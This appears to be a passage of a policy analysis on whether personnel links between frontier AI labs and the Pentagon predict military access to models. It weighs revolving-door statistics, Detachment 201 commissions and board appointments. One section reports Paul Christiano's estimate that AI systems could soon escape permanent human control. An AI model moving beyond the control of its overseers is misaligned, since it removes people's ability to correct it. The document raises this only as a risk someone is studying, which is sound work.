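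Federal law (18 U.S.C. 208) also bars officials from taking part in a matter that affects their own financial interests unless they receive a waiver or qualify for an exemption. Lab employees often hold company stock, so a researcher who joined the Pentagon would usually have to sell it or stay out of decisions about the former employer. As a result, the official who knows most about a lab's models may be barred from working on its contract.

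Other arrangements let lab staff advise the military without leaving their companies. The executives the Army commissioned as officers are the best-known example. OpenAI has also said it will join a Pentagon working group on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security, with leaders from frontier labs, cloud companies and the department's policy and operational staff. If the group meets regularly, it could affect what the labs develop and what the Pentagon asks for more than any single appointment could, because its members still have authority inside their companies. Its effect on access would depend on whether the labs changed their products or terms as a result.

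### Paul Christiano, a government tie that is not military

In September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board while he still worked for the government. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research center and helped oversee Anthropic. According to Financial News, he gave up the Anthropic role when he joined the government in 2024. There he worked on testing frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor.

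News reports differed on Christiano's roles at OpenAI and in government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he would join the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit, while Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but remained an adviser elsewhere in the Commerce Department. According to the OpenAI Foundation, however, he has a vote on the Foundation's board and sits on its safety committee, but only observes the board of the business. It says he also remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI and will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

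Christiano could belong on a list of ties between labs and national security institutions because CAISI runs some of its tests in classified settings. He might even rank above Nakasone because his government post is current. But CAISI is part of a civilian department, and his recusal from evaluations prevents him from testing OpenAI's models for the government while he helps oversee the company.

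Christiano's stated reasons for joining were not military either. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes a risk that AI systems will soon improve so quickly that people permanently lose control of them. His subjective estimate of this risk is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants to strengthen OpenAI's safety oversight.

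OpenAI also had a procedural reason to make such an appointment. Under its restructuring, it had until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only on the Foundation's board. Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI had not named one after ten months. Christiano's position appears to meet the requirement, regardless of OpenAI's relationship with the Pentagon.

Financial News reports a different suspicion, that labs recruit government experts to influence regulation. The concern is reasonable when an official advises the government on AI safety while helping to govern an AI company, and recusal may not fully resolve it. But influence over a regulator would not give the military access to a model. A lab worried about losing control of its systems would have about as much reason to appoint Christiano whether or not it had military customers, so his appointment is little evidence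 either way about militarization (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

Christiano's seat could even reduce military access. He has joined the same committee as Nakasone, with the same power to halt a release. If he persuaded the other members that a new model was unsafe, the Pentagon might have to wait for it like other users.

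## Counts of former officials and studies of their effect

A long list of former officials at a lab is weak evidence of military access, because most large American companies have former officials in senior posts. Having a former defense official is stronger evidence, since fewer ordinary companies have one. Companies that hire people straight from a government agency tend to win more contracts from it, but much of the increase comes before the hire arrives.

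### The Revolving Door Project's tracker

The tracker that the Revolving Door Project published in August 2026 covers senior officials from the Biden administration who now work in the AI industry or sit on its boards. The group's staff searched for such people, judged their seniority by job title and responsibilities, and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. They found more than 100. A newsletter from the Revolving Door Project gives the numbers for four companies:

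| Company | Former Biden officials | Where they had worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Included Commerce, Defense, Justice, Treasury and the White House |
| Anthropic | 14 | Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State and the White House |
| Meta | 9 | State and the White House |
| Palantir | 3 | Included Defense and Homeland Security |

The count does not measure military work. Palantir ranks last despite its very large Pentagon contracts, and OpenAI has seven times as many people on the list. Palantir may have hired its former officials earlier, from other administrations, and this tracker would not include them. None of Meta's nine came from the Defense Department, and one manages Meta's child safety project.

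The list also understates the labs' totals because it covers only the Biden administration. It excludes Dan Driscoll, Dean Ball and Chris Liddell, who all served under Trump. The group left such people out because it aims to keep the former Biden officials out of senior posts in the next Democratic administration, especially posts dealing with AI policy or government purchasing. It argues that AI companies are hedging between the parties. If so, a lab preparing for a Democratic president would hire many of the same people as a lab preparing for military work.

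The number of former officials hired also depends on the supply of candidates. Thousands of Biden appointees needed new jobs in January 2025, when the labs were growing quickly. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may also have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay, but says they could have found work outside AI.

The total of more than 100 also includes people at chip makers, lobbying groups, investment firms and consultancies with AI clients. The four companies in the table account for only 48. Because the group campaigns against these hires, it has little reason to ask how many former officials work in other industries. The lack of that comparison is a more serious problem for the inference than any error in the list, since readers can check the individual careers themselves.

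The tracker does not adjust for company size, though Meta has many times as many employees as OpenAI. *Investing in Political Expertise* (Hall and Sun, 2026) gives some idea of what is normal. It uses LinkedIn profiles to estimate how many people work on politics inside American companies. The average Fortune 100 company has about 18 lobbyists and 52 policy staff. Across the paper's whole sample, nearly 70% of lobbyists had worked in state or national government, compared with less than 2% of policy staff. If those shares hold for the Fortune 100, the average company in that group has 13 or 14 former government employees in these jobs alone.

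OpenAI's count of 22 therefore looks fairly ordinary for a company of its importance. The comparison is rough, because Hall and Sun count anyone who has worked in government, while the tracker counts only senior people from one administration. But Hall and Sun's results suggest that companies mostly want former officials for jobs that involve talking to current officials, whatever the subject.

### How common former officials are at ordinary companies

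The S&P 500, an index of the largest listed American companies, is a useful starting point for estimating the base rate of former officials at companies without military work. *Leave the Door Open?*, by Eckstein, Granov and Shillo, uses the proxy statements that all 500 companies filed before their shareholder meetings to record the careers of 6,430 directors and top executives. Of these people, 495 (7.7%) were former officials, and 298 of the 500 companies (59.6%) had at least one.

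Suppose these companies represent ordinary firms, and every lab heading for operational military use has a former official in a similar post. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.596, or about 1.7, which is the maximum because the numerator is a probability and cannot exceed 1. If the probability of operational use was 25% beforehand, learning that a lab has a former official in such a post would raise it to 36% at most.

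The category of former officials is broad, however, and includes 65 people from the Federal Reserve, many of whom had been directors of its regional banks, as well as 32 state politicians and 30 people from foreign governments. Only 83 had last served in the armed forces and 30 in the Department of Defense. Together these 113 make up 23% of the former officials and 1.8% of everyone in the sample.

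The breakdown by agency counts people, so the share of companies with a former defense official has to be estimated. It is at most 113 out of 500, or 22.6%. If the 113 were spread among the companies at random, about 101 companies (20%) would have at least one. Under the same assumption, 314 companies would have a former official of any kind, which is close to the actual 298, so the assumption is probably good enough here. With a base rate of 20%, the highest possible likelihood ratio is about 5.

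The index also includes defense contractors, which do military work themselves. About 26 of the former officials had moved from defense posts to defense companies. Excluding these officials lowers the base rate to about 16% and raises the highest possible ratio to about 6.

Even fewer companies have someone who recently left the Pentagon. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025) covers 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018, including many smaller ones, and a wider range of senior jobs. In an average year, 51.8% of the companies had someone who had worked for a federal executive agency, but only 6.1% had someone who had joined within two years of leaving the Department of Defense.

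| Sign | Base rate | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest result from 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any former official, S&P 500 | 59.6% | 1.7 | 36% |
| Former military or Pentagon official, S&P 500 | About 20% | About 5 | 62% |
| Recent Pentagon official, wider sample | 6.1% | 16 | 84% |

The earlier worked example assumed that 60% of labs not heading for operational use had a former general on the board. That is about right for former officials of any kind, but much too high for generals at ordinary companies. Even the 20% figure is probably too high for generals, because the 83 military people may not all have been senior officers. If 20% of labs not heading for operational use and 90% of militarizing labs had a general, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5 and the result would be 60%, compared with 33% in the example.

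But few ordinary companies own anything that foreign intelligence services want as much as a frontier model, so they are a poor comparison for a lab in this respect. Labs with no military customers would be the ideal comparison, but there are too few of them to give a reliable rate. If 40% of them would appoint a former defense official for advice about spies and hackers, the highest possible ratio would fall to 2.5. Paul Nakasone is in the last row of the table because he joined OpenAI's board a few months after leaving the NSA, but the company said it wanted him for that kind of advice.

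Comparisons also need to cover the same kinds of post. Eckstein and colleagues looked only at directors and a few top executives, so their figures would not normally include a company's head of government sales. If OpenAI had been in the sample, Katrina Mulligan and Joseph Larson would probably have been left out. Counting every former official at a lab, but only those at the very top of other companies, makes the lab look more unusual than it is.

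### Counts at defense contractors

The Pentagon's suppliers differ widely in how many of its former officials they employ, and the size of their contracts explains only part of the difference. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) matched the Pentagon's personnel records with tax data and records from 14 large contractors. In 2019 these companies employed 1,718 senior or acquisition officials who had left the department in the previous six years.

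Raytheon Technologies employed 315 of the former officials, and Lockheed Martin 253. McKesson, which distributes medicines, employed 10 or fewer, despite Pentagon contracts worth $2.7 billion that year. BAE Systems and Atlantic Diving Supply each had contracts worth about $3.1 billion, but BAE, which develops weapons, employed 108 of the former officials, while Atlantic Diving Supply, which mainly sells commercial products, employed 10 or fewer.

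The likely reason is that a company developing a weapon has to understand what the Pentagon wants and how it manages programs much better than a company selling finished goods does. A lab that sells the military the same model as everyone else should therefore have hiring patterns more like McKesson's than Raytheon's. If a lab hired dozens of former program managers and contracting officers, it would be reasonable to suspect it was building something specifically for the military, which could mean level 4.

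Famous hires would be a poor guide to such a change, because most of the people who distinguish a weapons company from an ordinary supplier would never appear in a news story about the revolving door. About 94% of the 1,718 were acquisition officials, who had run programs or handled contracts, and only 75 were retired generals or admirals.

Even the companies do not know exactly how many former officials they employ. Ten of the contractors gave GAO lists totaling 816 former officials, but the government's records showed 1,149 at the same companies. A tracker that relies on public biographies probably misses an even larger share, especially of less senior people.

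Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an earlier GAO count found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006. At least 422 of them could have worked on contracts connected with their old agencies, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen. The two totals cannot show whether moves from government to contractors have become more or less common, because the later count covers far fewer companies.

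GAO was checking whether former officials followed the ethics rules, so it did not test whether they brought in business. Its figures don't show whether Raytheon wins contracts because it employs former officials or employs them because it has contracts to manage.

### Career histories at Chinese labs

Researchers have also traced careers at Chinese labs, but their results cannot be compared directly with the American figures. In a 2025 study for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced more than 200 researchers credited on papers by the Chinese lab DeepSeek and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. They recorded the researchers' universities and employers to learn where DeepSeek's talent came from, while the American counts record the government posts of directors, executives and policy staff. A DeepSeek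 researcher who studied at a university with military contracts is not a former official, any more than an MIT graduate is. State institutes also employ many of China's scientists, including plenty with no military role, so the base rate of state employment is different. Chinese law also requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so the government may need fewer personal connections to get a lab's help.

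### Do former officials bring in contracts?

Emery and Faccio have the most detailed evidence on whether companies win more business after hiring former officials. They matched the careers of 420,153 people in senior corporate jobs with federal contract records from 187 agencies. For each company and agency, they compared the years around a hire with the period three or more years before it. Their main results concern people who joined a company within two years of leaving the agency, usually within a few weeks.

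In an average year, a company had a 2.75% chance of signing a contract with a given agency. After hiring someone from that agency, its chance was 2.0 to 2.4 percentage points higher than it had been three or more years before the hire. Relative to the average, this is an increase of 74% to 87%. But the chance was already 75% higher in the year before the hire.

| Year | Increase, all companies (percentage points) | Increase, compared with similar companies (percentage points) |
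|---|---|---|
| Two years before the hire | 1.1 (not significant) | 1.1 (not significant) |
| One year before | 2.1 | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Year of the hire | 1.5 (not significant) | 1.5 (not significant) |
| One year after | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Two years after | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Three or more years after | 2.0 | 2.1 |

An increase marked "not significant" is small enough, given the uncertainty, that it could easily be due to chance.

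The method accounts for reverse causation from growth that raises a company's sales to every agency, and from an agency's decision to buy more from a whole industry. It cannot fully account for a change in one company's dealings with one agency. If a company hires a colonel because it expects to sell more to the Army, the hire will coincide with a rise in contracts even if the colonel makes no difference.

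Emery and Faccio compared companies that made such hires with companies that did not but were in the same industry and had similar assets, profits and market valuations. The increase in contracts after the hire remained, but the increase in the year before became smaller and was no longer significant. They found no increase after companies hired people who had left government more than two years earlier, typically about 14 years earlier. This suggests that recent knowledge or contacts are useful, because a general talent for business would not fade so quickly.

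When former officials left a company, its contracts did not fall significantly, which fits less well with the idea that the officials themselves bring in the work. The officials may have passed on what they knew, or the company may have kept customers it would have won anyway. Emery and Faccio conclude that companies tend to hire from an agency when they expect to do more business with it. They found little sign that the jobs were rewards for earlier favors. For example, companies did not win more contracts before hiring presidential appointees who left after an election, although those officials had the power and the motive to help a future employer.

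A hire can still be evidence of a contract even if it did not cause it. Going from a 2.75% chance to about 5% multiplies the odds by 1.9. If the same ratio applied to labs, a hire straight from the Pentagon would raise a 25% probability of a Pentagon contract to 38%. That contract could be of any kind, including one only for office software.

The hires may also affect contracts after they are signed. Contracts that companies signed while they had a recent former official in a senior post were more than twice as likely to be renegotiated at a higher price. The effect was concentrated in fixed-price contracts, which are usually simpler, so the companies were probably not hiring former officials just to cope with difficult projects. A lab's former officials might likewise have more influence over later changes to an agreement than over whether the Pentagon signs it, though higher prices are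 not the same as wider military use.

*Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013) provides a cleaner test of causation. It examines publicly traded American companies around the 1994 election, when Republicans took control of both the House and the Senate, a result that an individual company could hardly have brought about. Companies whose directors had ties to the winning party saw a large increase in government contracts, and companies with ties to the losing party saw a large decrease. The results held after Goldman and colleagues controlled for industry and several other company characteristics.

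This is good evidence that connections can help companies win contracts, but it concerns connections to the party in power. By the same logic, the former Biden officials on the tracker should have been least useful for winning contracts after Trump returned to office in January 2025. A career officer such as Nakasone, who ran the NSA under presidents of both parties, may lose less of his value when the administration changes. A count that treats these officials alike could easily rise while a lab's influence at the Pentagon falls.

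### What investors expect from former Pentagon officials

If former officials bring in valuable business, we might expect investors to buy a company's shares when it announces that it has hired one. Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, tested this using the Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees of six administrations, from George H. W. Bush to Obama. They compared the change in each company's share price with the change predicted by its usual relationship to the wider market.

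Across 85 announcements that a company had hired a former appointee, the company's share price rose by an extra 0.79% on average on the first day and 1.05% over two days. This evidence is fairly weak because both results are significant only at the 10% level. Leaving out the most extreme price changes weakened it further, so a few large jumps account for part of the average. The rise was larger for new directors than for other hires, at 1.29% over two days, but it was no larger for the most senior former officials than for the rest.

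Daily share prices make reverse causation easier to handle than annual contract records do. If a company had announced a contract a month before the hire, its share price would already have reflected the contract. Luechinger and Moser also excluded announcements that coincided with other important company news, and they found no comparable rise in share prices on earlier dates when no appointment had happened.

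The share price still cannot show why investors were pleased. They may have expected the former official to win contracts, or they may have taken the hire as a sign that the company already expected more Pentagon business, as an outside observer might when a lab hires a former official. In the second case, the hire would be useful evidence even if the person contributed nothing.

The results were stronger when the Pentagon recruited someone with ties to a company. Across another 85 announcements, the company's shares rose by an extra 0.82% on the first day, and by 1.20% when the appointment was more surprising. Investors apparently valued a connection inside the Pentagon at least as much as the hiring of a former official. However, Luechinger and Moser also describe an earlier study that found that the share prices of companies linked to Vice President Dick Cheney did not react significantly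 to important news about him.

These percentages would give absurd results for a frontier lab. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, a 0.79% rise would add nearly $4 billion, more than a thousand times its $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command. Even if investors had valued Nakasone's appointment that highly, military sales would probably not have been the reason.

### Do these findings apply to AI labs?

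The findings apply only partly to labs. The GAO figures apply least, because companies such as Lockheed Martin depend on the Pentagon for much of their revenue. When such a company hires a former program manager, defense work is by far the most likely reason. A lab earns most of its money from businesses and consumers, and also has to deal with the government over regulation, exports, data centers and espionage. The same hire is therefore weaker evidence of military work at a lab.

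Emery and Faccio's results are more relevant, since most of the companies they studied were not defense contractors. But the results are averages across industries in which agencies often have many possible suppliers. Only a few companies can supply a frontier model, so former officials may have less effect on which company wins a contract.

However, the first few former officials a lab hires could make a much larger difference than the average in any of these studies. Raytheon already employs hundreds of people who understand military purchasing, so one more probably changes little. A lab that has never sold to the Pentagon may not know which office has the money or how to get a product approved. If early hires do matter more, a lab's first experienced procurement official would be much more worth noticing than its twentieth.

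The studies also don't measure access to a product. A contract for chatbot training and a contract to run a model on a secret network both count as contracts, though they belong at different levels of access. Emery and Faccio also took their contract data from the government's main spending website, which leaves out some of the military agreements that labs sign. Someone repeating their study with AI companies could miss an agreement that followed a hire and wrongly conclude that the hire had led to nothing.

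Better data would help, but a statistical study still could not reliably separate the effect of a lab's former officials from the effect of having a model the Pentagon wanted. There are too few cases, since the United States has about five frontier labs and most of their Pentagon agreements date from 2025 or later. Emery and Faccio, by contrast, could look for small effects because they had thousands of companies and 19 years of records.

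## Detachment 201: technology executives as Army Reserve officers

Detachment 201 is probably the best-known tie between the military and the AI industry, but it is weak evidence that the military is gaining access to frontier models. The unit consists of seven technology executives who advise the Army part-time, and by the summer of 2026 only one of them still worked for a frontier lab. OpenAI aroused suspicion by announcing a Pentagon contract three days after one of its executives joined. A month later, though, Anthropic, Google and xAI received similar contracts without having anyone in the unit.

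### The seven officers

The Army commissioned four executives as lieutenant colonels on June 13, 2025, and three more on June 10, 2026. The 201 in the detachment's name refers to the code that a web server returns when it has created something new. The table lists all seven members' affiliations from the Army's announcement of the second group (U.S. Army, 2026), along with later news about Kevin Weil.

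| Officer | Joined | Post on joining | Latest known post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyam Sankar | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Palantir | Same |
| Andrew Bosworth | 2025 | Chief technology officer, Meta | Same |
| Kevin Weil | 2025 | Chief product officer, OpenAI | Head of his own company, Warp Sciences |
| Bob McGrew | 2025 | Adviser, Thinking Machines Lab; formerly OpenAI's chief research officer | Same |
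| Dane Knecht | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Cloudflare | Same |
| Sam Pullara | 2026 | Chief technology officer, Sutter Hill Ventures | Same |
| Serkan Piantino | 2026 | None listed; formerly at Facebook AI Research and Reddit | None listed |

Weil left OpenAI ten months after he joined the Army. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reported his departure in April, after he had moved from products to a science project. In October he launched Warp Sciences, which is building an automated laboratory for drug chemistry, with $215 million from investors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*. He apparently stayed in the Army Reserve after leaving OpenAI, since Stan (2026), in *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*, still counted him among the unit's seven members in June.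 Officers keep their commissions when they change employers. In May, a month after OpenAI lost its only member of the unit, the Pentagon named it among the companies whose AI would run on classified networks.

Only Weil and Bosworth had jobs at frontier labs when they joined. McGrew had left OpenAI the year before and was advising Thinking Machines Lab, a newer AI company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief. Piantino helped found the research group that became the core of Meta's AI work, but he had since been a vice president at Reddit. The Army wants candidates with at least ten years' experience and a record of growing organizations. An executive at Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, fits that description as well as one at OpenAI. The Army's choices in 2026 would be hard to explain if it had created the unit to get access to frontier models.

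### Fourteen days a year

Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026) reports that the officers who joined that year each signed an eight-year Reserve contract as an Individual Mobilization Augmentee, a reservist who fills a single post in an active organization instead of training with a reserve unit. They must serve at least 112 hours a year, about 5% of a full-time working year, and can do some of this remotely.

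The executives trained for less time than other new officers. Those who joined in 2025 took a two-week course, partly online, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025). The 2026 group has to meet the requirements of the Army's standard six-week course, including fitness tests and weapons qualification, but can do part of it online. The Army could make the executives lieutenant colonels without the Senate's approval, but needed that approval to make them full colonels.

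The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the armed forces' criminal law, generally applies to reservists only while they are on duty or in training, which for these officers is a small part of the year. During that time they must obey lawful orders. For the rest of the year Bosworth answers to Meta. Even while he is on duty, the Army can direct only his own military work, because Meta owns its models and an order to one of its executives does not transfer them to the Army.

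The Army could also call these officers up for longer. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, called them "deployable assets" in an interview quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026). Mobilizing Bosworth would give the Army a full-time adviser and take an executive away from Meta, but it would not put a Meta model on a military network. By contrast, the scientists General Groves wanted to commission at Los Alamos would have spent all their time as officers building the weapon itself.

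The ethics laws also treat a reservist's work for the Army and for the company differently. A reservist on active duty for training counts as a special government employee, so the conflict-of-interest law for officials, 18 U.S.C. 208, covers the Army work. A related law, 18 U.S.C. 205, limits how far reservists can represent their companies before the government while off duty. This limit is much looser for those who have served 60 days or fewer in the past year, and mainly covers specific matters they handled as officers. An executive who serves the minimum could therefore advise the Army one week and try to sell it his company's products the next, as long as the two subjects were separate.

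### What the officers have worked on

The Army credits the four executives who joined in 2025 with influencing several projects in their first year. They advised on analyzing data about munitions supply chains, on investment in Army-owned arsenals, depots and ammunition plants, and on strategy for autonomous systems and defending against drones. A spokesman repeated this list when DefenseScoop asked for more detail.

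Miller was a little more specific, saying the executives had helped the Army place software developers with combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division. He said they had also looked for ways to speed up production of critical munitions and to use self-driving car technology in flying and seagoing robots. Stan quotes a more modest description from the Army, which referred to "collaborative advisory and brainstorming sessions".

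None of this gives the Army access to a lab's model. An officer could recommend a language model for sorting supply data, and the Army might then buy one, but the purchase would need a contract, which would be much better evidence of access than the recommendation. The institution that published the list also wants the unit to look useful, so it would probably have said if the officers had helped the Army adopt a well-known AI model, unless that work was secret.

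Bosworth's service counts as militarization in a narrow sense, since a member of a lab's staff is serving a military purpose. But it may take only 14 days a year, and Meta has tens of thousands of other employees.

### The OpenAI contract

On June 16, 2025, three days after Weil joined the Army Reserve, OpenAI and the Pentagon announced a prototype agreement worth up to $200 million. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* noted the close timing, which naturally raises the suspicion that Weil's commission helped OpenAI win the contract or was part of the same bargain.

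Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) reported that the agreement came from the CDAO, which served the whole Pentagon, rather than from the Army.

The CDAO had been looking for frontier models for at least six weeks before the ceremony. Its public call for proposals, *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, invited companies to submit five-minute video pitches from May 1, 2025, and the office planned to start awarding contracts that month. OpenAI's award may not have come through this call.

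Agreements of this type, called "other transactions", avoid many of the normal purchasing rules but still take time. The Defense Innovation Unit, another Pentagon office that uses them to buy commercial technology, aims to go from a call for proposals to an award in 60 to 90 days. At that pace, work on OpenAI's agreement would have begun between mid-March and mid-April. According to *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, a former Pentagon contracting official said that companies other than xAI had been under consideration for months before the awards that followed in July.

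The contract therefore cannot have resulted from anything Weil did in his first three days as an officer. But the Army must have approached him and the other three well before the ceremony, even if it moved faster than the 18-plus months that direct commissions used to take. The recruitment and the contract talks probably overlapped, so the order of the two announcements does not show whether one influenced the other. Comparing OpenAI with the other labs is more useful.

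| Lab | Executive in Detachment 201, summer 2025 | Pentagon prototype agreement, summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | No | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No |

OpenAI and Meta each had an executive in the unit, but only OpenAI received an agreement. The three labs without an executive in the unit all received agreements with the same $200 million ceiling. Five labs are far too few to show that having an officer makes an agreement less likely. Meta also had less need of one, because it publishes the weights of its Llama models and had already allowed US national security agencies to use them. Still, the table contains no evidence that Weil's commission was necessary for OpenAI's agreement, or even helped.

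The Pentagon was already considering other labs before people became suspicious of OpenAI. The day after OpenAI's award was announced, a CDAO official told DefenseScoop that partnerships with other frontier companies would follow in the coming weeks. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained also contain many of the same terms for all four labs. Each agreed to forecast the risks of its future models, and engineers and policy experts from each were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The CDAO official had said that access to "top tier talent" from companies like OpenAI was critical. The contracts gave the Pentagon that access at all four companies, and probably much more contact with lab staff than Weil's part-time service did.

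Weil might still have helped OpenAI get its award four weeks before the others. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's agreement in June, although The Intercept dates all four to July. OpenAI also had other advantages. It already worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the nuclear weapons laboratories. Katrina Mulligan, who ran its national security partnerships, was a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army and had been at OpenAI for more than a year.

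xAI had no officer in the unit, but it had a more powerful tie in Elon Musk, who had recently been advising the White House. According to the former contracting official, xAI's award "came out of nowhere". Senator Warren asked the Pentagon whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government. If a personal connection did help a lab win one of these awards, Musk's is a much likelier candidate than Weil's.

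Some coincidence of this kind was also likely, because these companies deal with the Pentagon so often that critics could have found a suspicious deal near almost any date the Army chose for the ceremony. Shortly before Bosworth joined, Meta had announced that it and the weapons company Anduril would pursue military contracts together. Palantir, Sankar's employer, already had a $759 million Army contract for AI development.

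OpenAI's contract announcement was more informative than Weil's commission. OpenAI (2025) offered government customers its most capable models, hands-on support and, "on a limited basis", custom models for national security. A custom model for a military customer would be level 4 access. The offer shows that OpenAI was willing to supply one, though not that it had done so.

### Conflicts of interest and the Army's reply

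Critics worry mainly that the executives could profit from their own advice. MeriTalk reported that on July 1, 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. The group pointed out that the executives had kept their ties to industry and argued that they might use nonpublic government information to help their companies. The executives have far more money at stake in their companies than in the Army. Military.com estimated their Army pay at $10,000 a year and reported that Sankar had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024. Sankar promised to give his Army pay to a charity for soldiers.

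Military.com spoke with nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides. They strongly supported bringing technical experts into uniform, but nearly all criticized how the Army launched Detachment 201. Several feared that competitors would suspect favoritism whenever one of the executives' companies won a contract.

Others object that the executives became lieutenant colonels with no military experience, when career officers usually need more than a decade to reach that rank. Miller replied that the law allows the Army to consider education and expertise, and that units respond differently to someone in uniform. His reply has some merit, especially if the executives spend time with soldiers in the field. In the Pentagon, lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank that gets an officer into a meeting. But rank has little bearing on access to models. A civilian consultant could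 give the same advice, as Eric Schmidt did when he chaired a Pentagon advisory board while still at Google's parent company.

The Army has become clearer about its safeguards. In June 2025 a spokesman said that the executives would not make purchasing decisions, but he announced no clear rule requiring them to recuse themselves from matters involving their companies. A year later Lieutenant Colonel Orlandon Howard, another spokesman, told DefenseScoop that they must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests. They also have to file confidential financial disclosures and take ethics training every year. Lawyers review each task, and the officers cannot take part in choosing suppliers. The Army did not assign the second group to projects until it had reviewed their disclosures.

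These safeguards make the unit a poor way for the Army to gain access to a lab's models. Miller said that Sankar cannot work on AI programs as a reservist, so Sankar has helped the Army manage its personnel. The same approach would presumably have kept Weil away from decisions about language models while he worked for OpenAI. If lawyers apply the rules strictly, the officers will be especially limited in what they can say about the products their companies most want to sell.

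Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Army's lawyers apply the recusal rules, because the disclosures are confidential and the Army has not said which officer advised on which project. If Sankar worked on the munitions supply chain project, the lawyers would have had to decide whether his advice could affect Palantir's chances of selling its software for analyzing such data. The rules also cover only what the executives do for the Army, and the law leaves them considerable freedom to deal with the Pentagon for their companies.

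Members of Congress have apparently not written publicly about Detachment 201. Senator Elizabeth Warren's 2025 letter was about xAI, and her press secretary told DefenseScoop that she had not written to the Pentagon about its work with the other three labs (*Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*). Warren's office (2026) describes a later inquiry into plans to staff a new Pentagon contracting office with people from finance, technology and defense companies, at salaries of up to $438,000. Those appointments seem to pose a more serious conflict of interest than Detachment 201 does, because the new officials would work mainly on contracts.

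Even if companies gain influence over the Army, as the critics say, that would not give the Army control over a lab. The risk that executives will pass on inside information also matters less for labs that already have Pentagon agreements, because the 2025 contracts allow the Pentagon to brief all four companies on its plans for adopting AI.

### Commissions after 2026

The military is likely to keep commissioning technology workers. The U.S. Army says it has cut the time to bring in a directly commissioned officer from more than 18 months to about six. According to Task & Purpose, the Army is also recruiting people with three to five years in technology jobs to serve as lieutenants and captains in operational units or on command staffs. They would be far less famous than Bosworth, but their work could be closer to the systems soldiers use.

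The Navy has started a similar program, the Navy Innovation Unit. Its recruits can keep their private jobs (Jamison, 2026, *Navy Launches Recruitment Drive for Commercial Technology Experts*). In November, Harper (2026) reported in *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* that the unit was bringing together 15 existing reservists who work in Silicon Valley and 10 people from the private sector. The newcomers enter as lieutenant commanders or commanders, equivalent to majors and lieutenant colonels in the Army. About 300 people applied for the 10 places.

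Detachment 201 may not last as long as the recruitment process behind it. General Randy George and Dan Driscoll, who led the Army when it created the unit, had both left their posts by the autumn of 2026, and Driscoll went to OpenAI. The Army also sometimes gives up on new units quickly. Fortune (2026) reported in September that senators were objecting to the elimination of a specialized drone unit the Army had set up the previous November. The executives who joined Detachment 201 in 2026 have contracts until 2034, but a new Army secretary could stop giving them much to do.

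It is also unclear whether many of the new officers will come from frontier labs. None of the three executives who joined Detachment 201 in 2026 came from one, and the Navy's personnel chief described the Navy's newcomers only as founders and chief executives. The Navy says it will consider applicants' open-source work, patents and published research, which would suit a lab researcher better than the Army's preference for people who have run growing companies.

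As more technology workers take commissions, some will work at frontier labs because the labs employ so many technical people. A single commission will then be even weaker evidence of militarization than Weil's was. A cluster, such as five engineers from one lab joining the same command within a few months, would deserve more attention. The command might be preparing to use that lab's model, though one engineer could also have recruited the rest.

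## Comparing the labs: did personnel ties predict Pentagon access in 2026?

Personnel ties poorly predicted which labs' models the Pentagon accepted on its classified networks in 2026. Anthropic began the year with several former national security officials and Claude already on those networks, but by October the Pentagon had stopped using its products. Reflection AI, a start-up that had not released a model to the public, got an agreement for the same networks in May.

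The table lists each lab's personnel ties known at the start of 2026 and the Pentagon's level of access, on the five-level scale, at the start and end of the year. "Missing" marks a gap in the evidence and does not mean a lab had no ties.

| Lab | Known ties, January 2026 | Pentagon access, January 2026 | Pentagon access, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone, Katrina Mulligan, Sasha Baker, Joseph Larson; Kevin Weil's Army commission | Prototype agreement; no classified agreement of its own | Levels 1 and 3 |
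| Anthropic | Tarun Chhabra, Richard Fontaine, an advisory council | Levels 3 and 4 | None, according to the Pentagon |
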